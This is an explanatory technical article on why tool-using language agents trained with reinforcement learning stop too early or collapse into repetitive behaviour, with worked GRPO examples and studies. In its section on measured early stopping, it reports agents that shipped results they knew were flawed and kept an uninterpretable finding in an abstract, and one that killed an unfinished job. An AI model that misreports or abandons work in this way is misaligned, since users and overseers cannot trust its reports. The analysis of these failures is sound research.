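# Premature termination and trajectory collapse in multi-turn tool-use reinforcement learning

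## What does it mean for a tool-using agent to stop too early or for its behaviour to collapse?

A tool-using agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching the web, running code or opening a web page. It reads the result of each action and continues until it gives an answer. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training then updates the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. Over a long training run, this sometimes produces agents that answer after one step when the task needs several, reason in text without using their tools, or repeat the same few phrases and actions whatever the question.

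Premature termination is when an agent answers before the work is done. Trajectory collapse is an umbrella term for a lasting loss of variety, length or validity in an agent's attempts during training. Definitions vary between papers, so we illustrate both terms with one small example before discussing causes. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

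### One question, four attempts

An agent that knows none of the relevant facts needs three searches to answer the question "Who was king of Denmark in the year the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born?" It has to find the architect, then his year of birth, then who was king that year.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions of this type, with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt contains the question and some instructions. The model must reason whenever it gets new information. It can search any number of times by writing a query between two search tags, and it gives its final answer between two answer tags. When the model closes a search tag, the surrounding program pauses it, runs the query, pastes the three best passages into the text and resumes the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026),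 a practical guide to this kind of training, still uses the 3-billion-parameter version as the baseline to beat, and describes the loop as think, search, read, answer.

In a good attempt, the model searches for the architect and reads about Jørn Utzon. It then searches for Utzon's birth year and finds 1918. It searches for the Danish monarch in 1918, finds Christian X, and gives that name as its answer. A scoring program returns 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no reward for the searches themselves. A score like this, given once at the end, is called an outcome reward.

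One response by the model, together with whatever the tool returns, is a turn. The whole sequence of turns in one attempt is a trajectory, or rollout. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of agents in small games and a web-shopping task, write it as

τ = {s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₖ}

where s is what the agent observes, a its response, r the reward for that turn and k the maximum number of turns. In the example s₀ is the prompt, a₀ is the first piece of reasoning with its query, and s₁ is the passages about Utzon. The first three rewards are 0, the fourth is 1, and the total R(τ) is 1.

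A single score means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in this literature, gets its comparison by sampling several trajectories for the same prompt, a group, and standardising their rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. Training makes a trajectory's tokens more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the trainer samples four trajectories and allows up to four actions in each.

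| Attempt | What the agent did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three searches, then an answer | Christian X | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | One search, then an answer | Frederik IX | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Two searches, then an answer | Frederik VIII | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Four searches, budget used up | none | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (The sample formula, which divides by three instead of four, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) GRPO assigns a trajectory's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, whether the token is part of a good search or a bad answer.

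If all four attempts fail, the mean, every numerator and the standard deviation are 0, so each advantage is 0/0. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, gives the formula with a small constant added to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero. The result is the same if all four attempts succeed. The group has used four full rollouts, but the update contains no information about which was better, even if one failed attempt found two of the three facts and another found none.

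### The rest of the update

GRPO takes much of its method from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model produced the trajectory. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above 1 + ε for a token with positive advantage, or to lower it below 1 − ε for a token with negative advantage. With ε at 0.2, training pushes a token from attempt 1 that had a probability of 0.10 up to 0.12, but no further. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, uses an ε of 0.28 for the upper limit, which would let the same token reach 0.128.

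PPO has a critic, a second network that estimates from any point in a trajectory how much reward is still to come. If the critic puts the expected reward at 0.2 after the prompt and at 0.6 once the year 1918 is in the text, the query that raised the estimate can receive its own credit even if the final answer is wrong. GRPO uses the group mean instead of a critic. It is not clear which method works better. Jin and colleagues compared the two on four model variants over seven question-answering datasets. GRPO had the higher average on three variants, each time by about 0.01, while PPO averaged 0.431 against GRPO's 0.350 on the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model. They still preferred PPO, because under GRPO the reward collapsed after many training steps.

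Two further terms affect the model's training whether or not it names the right king. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty grows as the model's choices drift away from those of a fixed reference model. Jin and colleagues use it, but Zhang and colleagues leave it out. The other term is based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are for a given input. Some trainers add a small entropy bonus to keep those choices varied; in *RAGEN* its weight is 0.001. When all four rewards in a group are equal, only these two terms still change the model. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation of one kind of collapse on this.

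Lastly, the passages about Utzon sit in the same text as the model's own words, but the model did not write them. Trainers therefore mask these tokens, leaving them out of the loss. Without the mask, attempt 1 would teach the model to produce Wikipedia paragraphs. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) says that masking lets the model learn when and how to search instead of learning to generate external content. The size of the benefit varies. For the 7-billion-parameter base model under PPO, Jin and colleagues report an average score of 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a simulated one, reports 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it (on a scale of 100) for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both comparisons give one score per configuration and no spread across runs, so the smaller gap in particular could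 be partly due to chance.

### Stopping, running out, and being cut off

Attempts 2 and 4 received the same advantage of −0.58, but they ended for different reasons. In attempt 2, the agent stopped by writing an answer when it could have searched again. In attempt 4, the environment truncated the trajectory because the agent had used up its four actions. These are the only two endings in *Search-R1*. If a response contains neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a sentence asking the model to rethink and counts the response as one action. Limits vary widely between papers; *RAGEN* allows 5 turns, and *ASTER* allows 50 tool calls.

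Reinforcement learning has long made this distinction. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for training environments, defines termination by the state the agent has reached and truncation by time running out. In its example, a racing agent should plan for exactly a set number of laps if the race really ends there, but should drive as if the race went on if the experimenter merely stops watching at that point. After a true ending, the value of the last step is just its reward, r. After a truncation it is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the state in which time ran out and γ is a discount on later rewards. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, implements the same split. In a test on a small grid with two goals, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that an agent whose learning rule treated the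 time limit as a real ending did not learn the best policy for unlimited time.

GRPO has no critic to estimate V(s′). Attempt 4 gets the same score as a wrong answer, even though it may have had all three facts in its context and needed only one more action.

In a newer kind of early ending, the trainer cuts an attempt short to save computation. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a predictor that estimates an unfinished trajectory's chance of success. When that estimate is high or low enough, their controller stops the rollout and uses the predicted outcome as the reward. With Qwen3-8B on simulated retail customer service, over three seeds, one setting saved 47.3% of the training computation and reached a pass rate of 31.9%, against 35.0% for ordinary GRPO and 20.8% for the untrained model. Gill and colleagues call the two trained results comparable because the difference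 is within one standard deviation, but they also report that early stopping kept only 78% of ordinary GRPO's gain over the untrained model. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a similar method for coding agents, stopping groups of attempts midway and computing advantages from scores for the unfinished work.

A falling average number of turns is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent has learned to quit. Somebody may have lowered the budget instead, or a controller may have become more confident.

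### Four things that go wrong

**Premature termination** occurs when the agent ends its attempt although further available steps would probably have improved the result. In Attempt 2, for example, the agent finds Utzon but never looks up his year of birth, and names a king who came to the throne in 1947. The word "available" excludes truncation and trainer cut-off. "Probably" is harder to pin down, but one can test it by returning to the point where the agent answered, making it take another turn, sampling a few dozen continuations, and checking whether more of them succeed.

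*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped too early on a research task with several stages. It wrote up a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and said it was ready for the next instruction. The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, included no experiments, and scored 0.

**Interaction collapse** occurs when, during training, an agent stops sustaining tool use over several turns and relies on internal reasoning, with few or trivial tool calls. In an invented trace, the agent writes nine paragraphs recalling Danish kings and modern architects, settles on Christian X, and answers after a single search for "Christian X king of Denmark", which could hardly have changed anything. Zhang and colleagues, who coined the term, saw this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers,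 the model drifted towards minimal tool use. When they rewarded correct answers only if the model had also called a tool, it made more calls at first but then often fell back to shallow checking.

In **the echo trap**, the agent converges on repetitive reasoning that earned reward earlier, and its performance later falls. This takes longer to see because it is defined by a change over training, which no single trajectory can show. For example, early in training the agent might plan each question afresh, and short plans beginning "The architect is well known, so one search will do" might happen to earn reward on easy questions. Two hundred updates later, nearly every attempt opens with that sentence, even when it is false, and the scores drop. Wang and colleagues first described the echo trap in *RAGEN*, where varied reasoning gave way to fixed phrasing.

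In **template collapse**, an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same input but no longer depends on what the input is. The agent can therefore look healthy to someone who examines only one input. For example, an agent asked about the Danish king four times might open with "Let me break this into parts", "First I should identify the key entities", "I will work backwards" and "A careful approach is best here". When asked who first isolated a certain chemical element, it uses the same four openings. The plans that follow are equally empty, so a reader could not tell from the reasoning which question the agent was asked.

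In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues state this with an identity from information theory, in which X is the input and Z the reasoning:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The total variety of reasoning, H(Z), is the part that depends on the input plus the part that varies within one input. Suppose there are two equally common questions and four equally common openings. If both questions draw on all four openings, the variety within an input is 2 bits and the dependence on the input is 0. If each question has two openings of its own, the split is 1 bit and 1 bit. The total is 2 bits both times, yet only the second agent is responding to what it was asked. (Estimating these quantities during a real run is a problem in its own right.)

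A fifth term, the void turn, causes some confusion because it has two definitions. Under the strict definition, it is a turn with neither a complete tool call nor a final answer, such as a query that breaks off in the middle. Shi and colleagues define void turns more broadly, as responses that do not advance the task, and include premature termination among them. Attempt 2 would count only under the broad definition, since its answer is wrong but complete and well-formed.

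### One without the others

These problems sometimes occur together, but one can occur without the rest.

*RAGEN* gives the clearest example of collapse without early stopping. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Bandit, a single-turn task, and it fell into the echo trap even though it had no second turn to skip. Interaction collapse need not involve stopping early or scoring badly. The agent with nine paragraphs about kings got the right answer, and in *ASTER* the models first trained on demonstrations with sparse tool use did no better than the model that had no demonstrations and hardly used its tool. An agent with template collapse can make three searches on every question, each after the same empty plan. By definition, its reasoning still varies within each input, whereas in the echo trap that variety disappears. Premature termination can be a single event, so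 one bad stop by qwen3.7-max is not evidence that its training collapsed.

Training can also lead an agent to make too many tool calls. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) examined one *Search-R1* run of a 3-billion-parameter model at four checkpoints, with 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Even in attempts that ended correctly, the agent searched more and more after the answer had turned up. In attempts that timed out, the volume of text fell from 10,303 tokens before training to 636 at step 300, then rose to 7,675 by step 900, most of it redundant search. An evaluation at step 300 alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

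### Two hard cases for the definition

Suppose the agent remembers the answer "Christian X" and gives it without searching. By the definition above, whether this is premature depends on how reliable its memory is. The objective in *CaRT* (2025), which is about teaching agents to recognise when they have enough information, offers a way to make this exact. An agent that stops at step t receives γᵗ times the reward for its answer, with γ at most 1. Another turn is therefore worth taking only if it raises the expected reward by more than a factor of 1/γ. If γ is 0.95, an agent that is right 90% of the time should continue only if another search would raise its accuracy above roughly 94.7%.

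*SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent systems, defines stopping too early differently, as ending a task before carrying out all logically required steps. If the three searches are required steps, the agent with the good memory stopped too early, which seems wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead uses whether the final output meets the goal. By that test, the agent with the good memory did not stop too early, but neither did an agent that picks one of three kings at random and happens to be right. A search would have raised the second agent's chance of being right from a third to near certainty, so it did stop too early and was lucky. Whether an agent stopped too early has to be judged by what it could expect when it stopped, and the eventual score is only a rough guide to that.

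*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent may declare a task complete only if recorded tool results support every part of its answer. An answer from memory fails this test however reliable the memory is. This is too strict for a general definition, but an experimenter can check it without guessing what might have happened next. Liu started agents from checkpoints where the evidence was known to be incomplete and counted how often they stopped anyway. The tasks were synthetic and the study involved no training. An existing controller let the agents stop in 40 of 66 trajectories, a language model that judged the full record in 18, and the evidence check in none. A rule can also get a low count by hardly ever permitting stopping, so it matters how often it blocks an agent whose work is complete. The language model did this in 21 of 66 such trajectories.

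The other hard case is a task that nobody could complete, such as finding the king's house number in a street that the corpus never mentions. After two or three sensible searches, the agent reports that it cannot find the information. This is not premature termination, because no further step would have helped. But the agent has not met the goal, so *Diagnosing with Insights* would flag it unless the goal allowed for such a report. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) makes the needed distinction between feasibility, which is a property of the task, and success, which also depends on the agent.

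*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, points out that the reason to decline may become visible only through the tools. An agent that gives up on the house number before its first search has therefore still stopped too early, if a justified refusal counts as a better result than a guess that the task is hopeless. An exact-match reward gives 0 both to an agent that searched and reported honestly and to one that never searched, so every trajectory in a group made up of these two kinds has an advantage of zero.

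## When does stopping early earn more reward than continuing?

At each turn, a tool-using agent can end its attempt and take the reward its work has earned so far, or it can take another turn. Call the reward for stopping now s. If the agent continues, it succeeds with probability p and gets W, or it fails and gets f. Either way it may pay a charge c for the extra turns. Continuing earns more on average when

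pW + (1 − p)f − c > s

or, rearranged,

p > (s + c − f) / (W − f)

Over many attempts, training pushes the agent towards whichever of stopping or continuing has the higher expected reward, without the agent having to calculate either. Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding if it continues, given its current skill. An agent that uses its fourth search badly has a low p at that point, even if a better agent would nearly always succeed from there. If training then makes fourth searches rare, the agent gets little practice at them and p may stay low.

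Partial credit alone does not favour stopping, although rewarding unfinished work may seem to give an agent less reason to finish it. For the question about the Danish king, suppose the trainer gives a reward of 0.2 for each of the three facts the agent finds, and 1 in total for a correct answer. An agent that has found Utzon and 1918 gets 0.4 if it stops. If it searches for the king and finds nothing, it still gets 0.4. So s equals f, c is 0, and continuing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above zero, and the two choices tie when it is zero.

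Suppose an agent can stop now with a reward of 0.4 or search for an answer that would raise the reward to 1. If searching carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent needs at least a 0.05 / 0.6, or 8.3%, chance of success to break even. If searching carries no penalty but a failed attempt forfeits the 0.4, it needs a 40% chance. Stopping can earn more than continuing only when continuing carries a penalty or puts earned reward at risk. This also holds for a pure outcome reward, where the expected reward for stopping is the chance that a guess made now is right. For an agent with no idea of the answer, that chance is 0, so it cannot lose by searching without a penalty.

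### What another turn can cost

The most direct reason stopping early can earn more reward is a penalty for every turn. At 0.01 a turn, five more turns subtract 0.05, which makes little difference when the agent has a fair chance of earning a reward of 1. On tasks the agent almost never solves, even a tiny penalty makes the shortest attempt the best one.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), an older paper on imitation learning, describes the same incentive in a more general form. It studies agents that get their reward from a classifier trained to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. An agent is usually treated as entering an "absorbing state" when its episode ends, where it stays forever and earns zero reward. Ending an episode therefore has a value of zero, even if nobody chose that value. To maximise its reward, the agent should finish as soon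 as it can if every further step earns a negative reward, and put off finishing if every step earns a positive one.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive case with three states, where the expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. With a fully trained classifier, the first step earns about 0.30, the last about 0.48, and a step backwards roughly nothing. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's direct route returns about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first step before continuing to the goal gets about 1.06, so looping earns more than imitating the expert. For the negative case, they describe a reward that can take either sign. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the unskilled agent, so most steps score below zero and agents commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. They address this by also learning a reward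 for the absorbing state that follows termination, so that finishing is worth more when the expert's demonstrations support it.

A per-turn bonus or penalty makes a language agent's total reward depend on the length of its trajectory. Adding 0.1 to the total of every trajectory has no effect under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. But adding 0.1 for every turn, such as a bonus for a correctly formatted call, raises the total more for longer trajectories.

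Discounting lowers each later reward in proportion to its size. Suppose later rewards are multiplied by 0.95 for each extra turn, and an agent holds 0.4, which it keeps on failure. For continuing to earn more than stopping, the agent needs a 3.5% chance of success if finishing takes one more turn, and 19% if it takes five. Discounting doesn't change the choice for an agent with an s of 0, because any positive reward is still better than none. If a wrong answer earns a negative reward, discounting favours delay, because the penalty also shrinks. The standard GRPO formula contains no discount, so these effects arise only when the trainer builds one into the reward, as *CaRT* does.

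Truncation can make guessing early worth more than continuing, because an agent that continues risks running out of actions and scoring 0. Suppose an agent has narrowed the Danish monarch to three candidates, so that a guess is right a third of the time. It has three actions left, and with two good searches it would answer correctly 80% of the time. But there is a 60% chance that one search goes astray and the agent runs out of actions before answering. Continuing is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, slightly less than guessing. If the environment instead let the agent guess when it reached the limit, with the same one-in-three chance of being right, continuing would be worth 0.52. The zero for running out, more than the difficulty of the question, is why guessing early earns more here. Some trainers mask truncated trajectories for this reason. The turn limit they choose also affects the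 agent's incentive to stop early, as well as the cost of training.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* uses two small environments to show how a deadline changes the best choice. In one, a grid with two goals, reaching one goal earns 50 and the other 20, each move costs 1, standing still is free, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to walk to the nearest goal if it can get there and otherwise to stand still. Standing still is correct when no goal is in reach, because moving has a cost (c > 0) and no chance of success (p = 0). An agent that cannot see the time always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot arrive. It persists too long because its estimates mix cases where the goal was in reach with cases where it was not.

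The other environment is a queue of cars, in which the agent earns a reward only if its car reaches the exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. This example assumes that the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying. With two steps left, it is better to wait once and then overtake if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately. Guessing an answer is a similar gamble for a search agent, and it is attractive when the agent has no time to do anything else.

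A language agent may be able to learn this timing without an explicit time input. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* notes that knowing the elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies, and an agent can usually infer the elapsed time from the earlier turns in its context. But an agent trained to hurry at turn four might also hurry when its users allow it forty turns.

Penalties for errors often act as penalties for taking turns. If tools fail on about a quarter of calls through no fault of the agent, a penalty of 0.1 for each error message lowers its reward by about 0.025 per call on average. The trainer may have meant to discourage malformed calls, but the penalty also discourages calling unreliable tools. A penalty for repetition is more selective, since an agent can avoid it by trying something new, but it can cancel reward that the agent has already earned.

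### Partial credit that the agent can lose

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained customer-service agents to cope with failing tools, and their reward combines most of these elements. In some episodes retrying works, in some the agent has to switch to another tool, and in some no route exists and it should hand the case to a human. If the agent completes the task, its reward is

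efficiency × repetition factor

and if it does not, its reward is

0.3 × (matched actions / required actions) × repetition factor

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 turns and then falls by 0.02 for each further turn. It never reaches the formula's floor of 0.3 because the episode ends at the 25-step limit, when efficiency is still 0.74. The repetition factor is normally 1, but three identical calls reduce it to 0.5 and four reduce it to 0.

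The partial credit creates differences in reward, which GRPO-style training needs to learn from a task. Chen and colleagues report that without it, 38% of their training tasks had no variance in reward.

An agent that has matched 80% of the required actions earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 by stopping. The table gives the chance of success above which continuing has the higher expected reward, calculated from the formula for several ways the rest of the attempt might go.

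| If the agent continues and succeeds | If it continues and fails | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (within 12 turns) | 0.24 (no repetition) | 0% |
| 1.00 (within 12 turns) | 0.12 (three identical calls) | 13.6% |
| 1.00 (within 12 turns) | 0 (four identical calls) | 24.0% |
| 0.84 (at turn 20) | 0 (four identical calls) | 28.6% |
| 0.74 (at turn 25) | 0 (four identical calls) | 32.4% |
| 0.50 (three identical calls) | 0.12 (three identical calls) | 31.6% |

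In the top row, the agent loses no reward if it continues and fails. It could even gain a little, since it might match more of the required actions and get up to 0.3. The 24% arises only because the repetition penalty can remove the entire 0.24.

The simulated tools can produce the situation in the last row. A tool that is not blocked for the whole episode fails at random at most twice in a row. After two failures, an agent that repeats the same call gets a clean response on its third try, but the formula halves its reward for making three identical calls, even if it completes the task. If the agent can't vary the call and its chance of finishing is below about 32%, it earns more on average by giving up with 0.24. This is an awkward incentive in an environment meant to teach recovery, although two failures in a row on the same tool will not be the usual case.

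The small weight on partial credit encourages the agent to continue. If the reward paid the full matched share, an agent that had matched 80% of the actions would earn 0.8 by stopping and would need an 80% chance of success to justify continuing. Chen and colleagues also left out any explicit reward for correctly giving up, partly because it could encourage premature stopping. As a result, when no route exists, an agent that hands over at turn 6 scores the same as one that tries different useless calls until turn 25, if both matched the same share of actions.

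For comparison, the untrained Qwen3-4B model completed 20.1% of 402 held-out retail tasks when tools failed and it had only the standard set of tools. This rate is an average over whole tasks, not the chance of finishing a task that is already 80% complete, but it suggests that thresholds between 14% and 32% are high enough to matter for a model of this size.

### How GRPO enlarges a small charge

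In the cases so far, a small per-turn penalty has had a small effect. GRPO changes this because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. The following figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. Four attempts at the same task take 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, with a penalty of 0.01 per turn. In one version, all four fail. In the other, only the longest attempt succeeds, earning 1 before the penalty.

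| Turns | Reward, all fail | Advantage | Reward, longest succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +1.34 | −0.02 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.45 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.63 |
| 8 | −0.08 | −1.34 | 0.92 | +1.73 |

When all four trajectories fail, their rewards differ by at most 0.06, and subtracting the mean alone would give advantages between −0.03 and +0.03. But the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.022, and dividing by it expands the range to ±1.34. The largest advantage is then nearly as large as the one a successful trajectory receives in the other version. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 per turn does not help, because the reward differences and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, leaving the advantages unchanged. This holds until the standard deviation is about as small as the constant that some trainers add to the denominator.

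When one of the four attempts succeeds, the length penalty has little effect. The three failures all get a negative advantage, and the shortest scores about the same as the longest. GRPO therefore reinforces quitting most clearly on tasks where every attempt in the group fails, which is where the agent most needs to try something longer.

How often a group contains no successful attempt depends on the success rate and the group size. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 4 contains no success 81% of the time, and a group of 16 contains none 44% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains none 85% of the time. Because all tasks share the same model parameters, a habit of quitting learned on tasks the model has almost no chance of solving could spread to ones it can solve, though these calculations don't measure how far.

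If all four attempts succeed, the advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This is less worrying, because the trainer usually wants the shorter of two correct solutions. These advantages could still reinforce the wrong behavior if the shortest success was a lucky guess.

Two details of Chen and colleagues' training limit the problem. They apply the efficiency discount only to completed tasks, so failures of different lengths earn the same reward unless they differ in matched actions or repetition. They also drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01. This filter would remove the group of four failures if the penalty were 0.001 per turn, but not if it were 0.01.

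The repetition penalty can still favour stopping. If three attempts stop with a reward of 0.24 and the fourth continues, repeats a call four times and gets 0, the three that stopped each receive an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth receives −1.73. If one of the three attempts that stopped had instead continued and succeeded with a reward of 1, the two remaining stops would each receive −0.35 and the success +1.67. Whether stopping is reinforced therefore depends on whether another attempt in the group succeeds.

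### How often current agents stop early

Two studies from 2026 measured early stopping in agents that people might use in practice. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* ran eight combinations of model and surrounding software once on each of 100 research tasks, with a fixed budget of time and tokens. The 800 trajectories averaged 92 steps. A judging agent then checked the logs, code and reports for 45 kinds of failure. It found established premature termination in 129 trajectories (16.1%) and a qualified case in another 108.

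The study defines premature termination narrowly, as giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of difficulty. Under the broader definition used for the Danish question, other categories would also contain cases. In 439 trajectories the agent ended its literature search too soon, although it usually went on to other work. In 660 it identified a severe flaw in its results but delivered them without fixing it. One agent wrote in its review that the model it had compared against was almost certainly broken, so its main finding was uninterpretable. Retraining that model or adding a simple comparison would have taken very little work, but the agent did neither and kept the finding in its abstract. If it had budget left, it stopped prematurely, even though the attempt was long and otherwise diligent.

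In 162 trajectories (20.2%), the agent made the opposite error and kept following a dead end, so these agents do not simply tend to quit early.

Some early endings do not seem to be responses to a penalty for continuing. One agent started a forecasting job in the background and then asked what the user would like it to do next. The software was not interactive, so nobody answered, and it killed the unfinished job. The judge classified this as an environment problem, but the effect was the same as quitting. The agent probably mistook an unattended run for a conversation, and changing the per-turn penalty would not fix that.

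The 16.1% figure is uncertain. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 trajectories overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the study reports no agreement figure for premature termination alone and treats the category it belongs to as less reliable than those that leave traces in files. The study also does not relate stopping to the remaining budget, so pressure from the limits may explain part of the rate.

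Liu's experiment was more tightly controlled. In the comparison described earlier, the existing controller allowed 40 unsupported stops in 66 trajectories, and the evidence check allowed none. A version of the controller without its single recovery attempt allowed 47. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of four decisions and three additional tool calls, and the main comparison used 22 synthetic tasks and three seeds. Liu planted the faults deliberately, so 40 in 66 is not an estimate of how often deployed agents stop too soon.

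Preventing a bad stop did not usually produce a finished task. Across all 132 trajectories, including those that began with complete evidence, the evidence check led to 97 supported completions and the controller led to 92. Removing 40 unsupported stops therefore gained only five supported completions. The check also used 0.9 more decisions per trajectory and about 4,650 more tokens. In the inequality at the start, p was often low for these agents within their budget. Stopping them saved computation, but the controller was wrong to label the work complete.

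Neither study shows that reinforcement learning caused the stopping. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* compares finished models from different developers and includes no earlier checkpoints of those models. Liu keeps one model fixed and changes only the rule that permits it to stop. Identifying the cause would require comparing the same model before and after training, with the same budget, with and without a penalty for continuing, and over several training runs.

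Chen and colleagues provide a partial comparison of step counts with and without training. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 11.9 steps on held-out tasks with working tools and 10.3 when tools failed, although recovering from failures should take more steps. Their training therefore cannot have caused the model to end attempts sooner when tools failed. The effect of training can be isolated by comparing trained and untrained agents that both had recovery advice in the prompt. Training raised their average from 12.8 steps to 13.4 with the standard tools, but lowered it from 12.5 to 11.7 when they also had alternative tools.

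During training, the share of episodes in which the agent handed the case to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3%. But the share of episodes with no possible solution also rose, from zero to as much as a quarter, so the whole increase in handoffs may have been appropriate. Without the note in the prompt, the trained model also completed more of the held-out tasks with failing tools, 26.4% against 20.1%. This evidence suggests that a reward that sometimes favours stopping did not produce an agent that generally stops sooner. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and there was no comparison run in which partial credit was safe from the repetition penalty.

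## How can scoring only the final answer penalise tool calls?

A failed attempt can contain good tool calls. Suppose all four attempts at the question about the Danish king began with the same search for the architect of the Sydney Opera House, and only attempt 1 ended with the right answer. GRPO gives a trajectory's advantage to every token in it, so this search gets +1.73 in attempt 1 and −0.58 in each of the other three. These contributions add up to zero, so the update does nothing on balance to make the search more likely, even though an agent that doesn't know the architect needs it.

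Failed attempts often seem to contain good tool calls. In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images by searching and zooming in, then compared the tool calls in failed and successful attempts at the same question. At a moderate similarity threshold, over half of the calls in failed attempts had a match in a successful one. This probably overstates the share of good calls, since their method treats any two image searches for the same question as identical, and a match doesn't show that the call helped. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether the first search in a wrong attempt retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on factual questions, it did in about 60% of wrong attempts by step 140 of training.

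*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that these contributions can add up to less than zero, even when most attempts succeed. If they only cancelled out, the agent would still learn which calls are useful, but slowly.

### How the total becomes negative

The study analyses multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), which copies each trajectory's reward to all its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation. A four-turn trajectory therefore counts twice as much as a two-turn one. Some training code works this way, while other code, including *Search-R1*'s, counts each trajectory's reward once.

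Take a group of three correct trajectories and one incorrect one. Each correct trajectory has 2 turns and 20 tool tokens, meaning tokens that the model wrote as part of a tool call. The incorrect one has 4 turns and 160 tool tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to correct trajectories, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.490. The advantage is 0.4 / 0.490 ≈ +0.816 for a correct trajectory and −0.6 / 0.490 ≈ −1.225 for the incorrect one. Summed over the tool tokens, this gives

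3 × 20 × 0.816 − 160 × 1.225 ≈ 49 − 196 = −147

The trainer then divides by the total number of tokens, which doesn't change the sign. Three of the four attempts succeeded, but the total credit for tool calls is negative.

The same steps give a general rule. Let M⁺ and M⁻ be the number of turns in correct and incorrect trajectories, and d⁺ and d⁻ the average number of tool tokens per turn in each. The mean reward is M⁺ / (M⁺ + M⁻), and standardising gives

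A⁺ = √(M⁻ / M⁺) and A⁻ = −√(M⁺ / M⁻)

The correct trajectories contain d⁺M⁺ tool tokens and the incorrect ones d⁻M⁻. Multiplying each count by its advantage and adding the results gives

d⁺M⁺ √(M⁻ / M⁺) − d⁻M⁻ √(M⁺ / M⁻) = √(M⁺M⁻) × (d⁺ − d⁻)

The square root is positive, so total tool credit is negative exactly when incorrect trajectories contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones (Proposition 3.1 of the study). In the example, total tool credit is √24 × (10 − 40) ≈ −147.

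The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign. After 300 training steps on each of four mathematics datasets, incorrect trajectories contained more tool tokens per turn than correct ones in every case, including one where the model answered 78% of the problems correctly.

The proposition is about a sum of coefficients, each of which multiplies a different gradient. It is exact only while the model still matches the one that produced the trajectories. If the sum is negative, the update puts more weight on discouraging the sampled tool tokens than on encouraging them, but the model won't necessarily call tools less often.

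### Long failures count for more

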